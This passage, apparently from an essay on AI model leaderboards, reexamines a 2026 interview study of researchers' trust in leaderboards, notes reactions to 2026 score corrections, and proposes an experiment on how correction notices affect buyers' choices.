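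*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) concludes from interviews with eight computer science researchers that all of them distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough guides. The details support a narrower conclusion, since five of the eight had known little or nothing about such leaderboards beforehand and only three described using them to narrow down a choice of models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Participants also asked for confidence intervals, and seven wanted to see costs. All eight preferred leaderboards that rank models by human votes, even though five raised the risk of vote manipulation.

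The 2026 cases show how some people reacted. The Next Web published a correction to its coverage. Motif demanded the detailed scores, and the ministry released them. Commentators questioned Artificial Analysis's motives when it reweighted its index. These reactions came from people with a strong interest in the results, and they don't show what ordinary buyers did.

An announced correction probably reduces trust in an evaluator less than one that outsiders discover, because readers can check the reason and see that the evaluator looks for its own mistakes. But frequent corrections could persuade buyers that no score is worth much. An experiment could test this by showing buyers the same leaderboard with a correction notice, a silent change or no change, and then asking them to choose a model.
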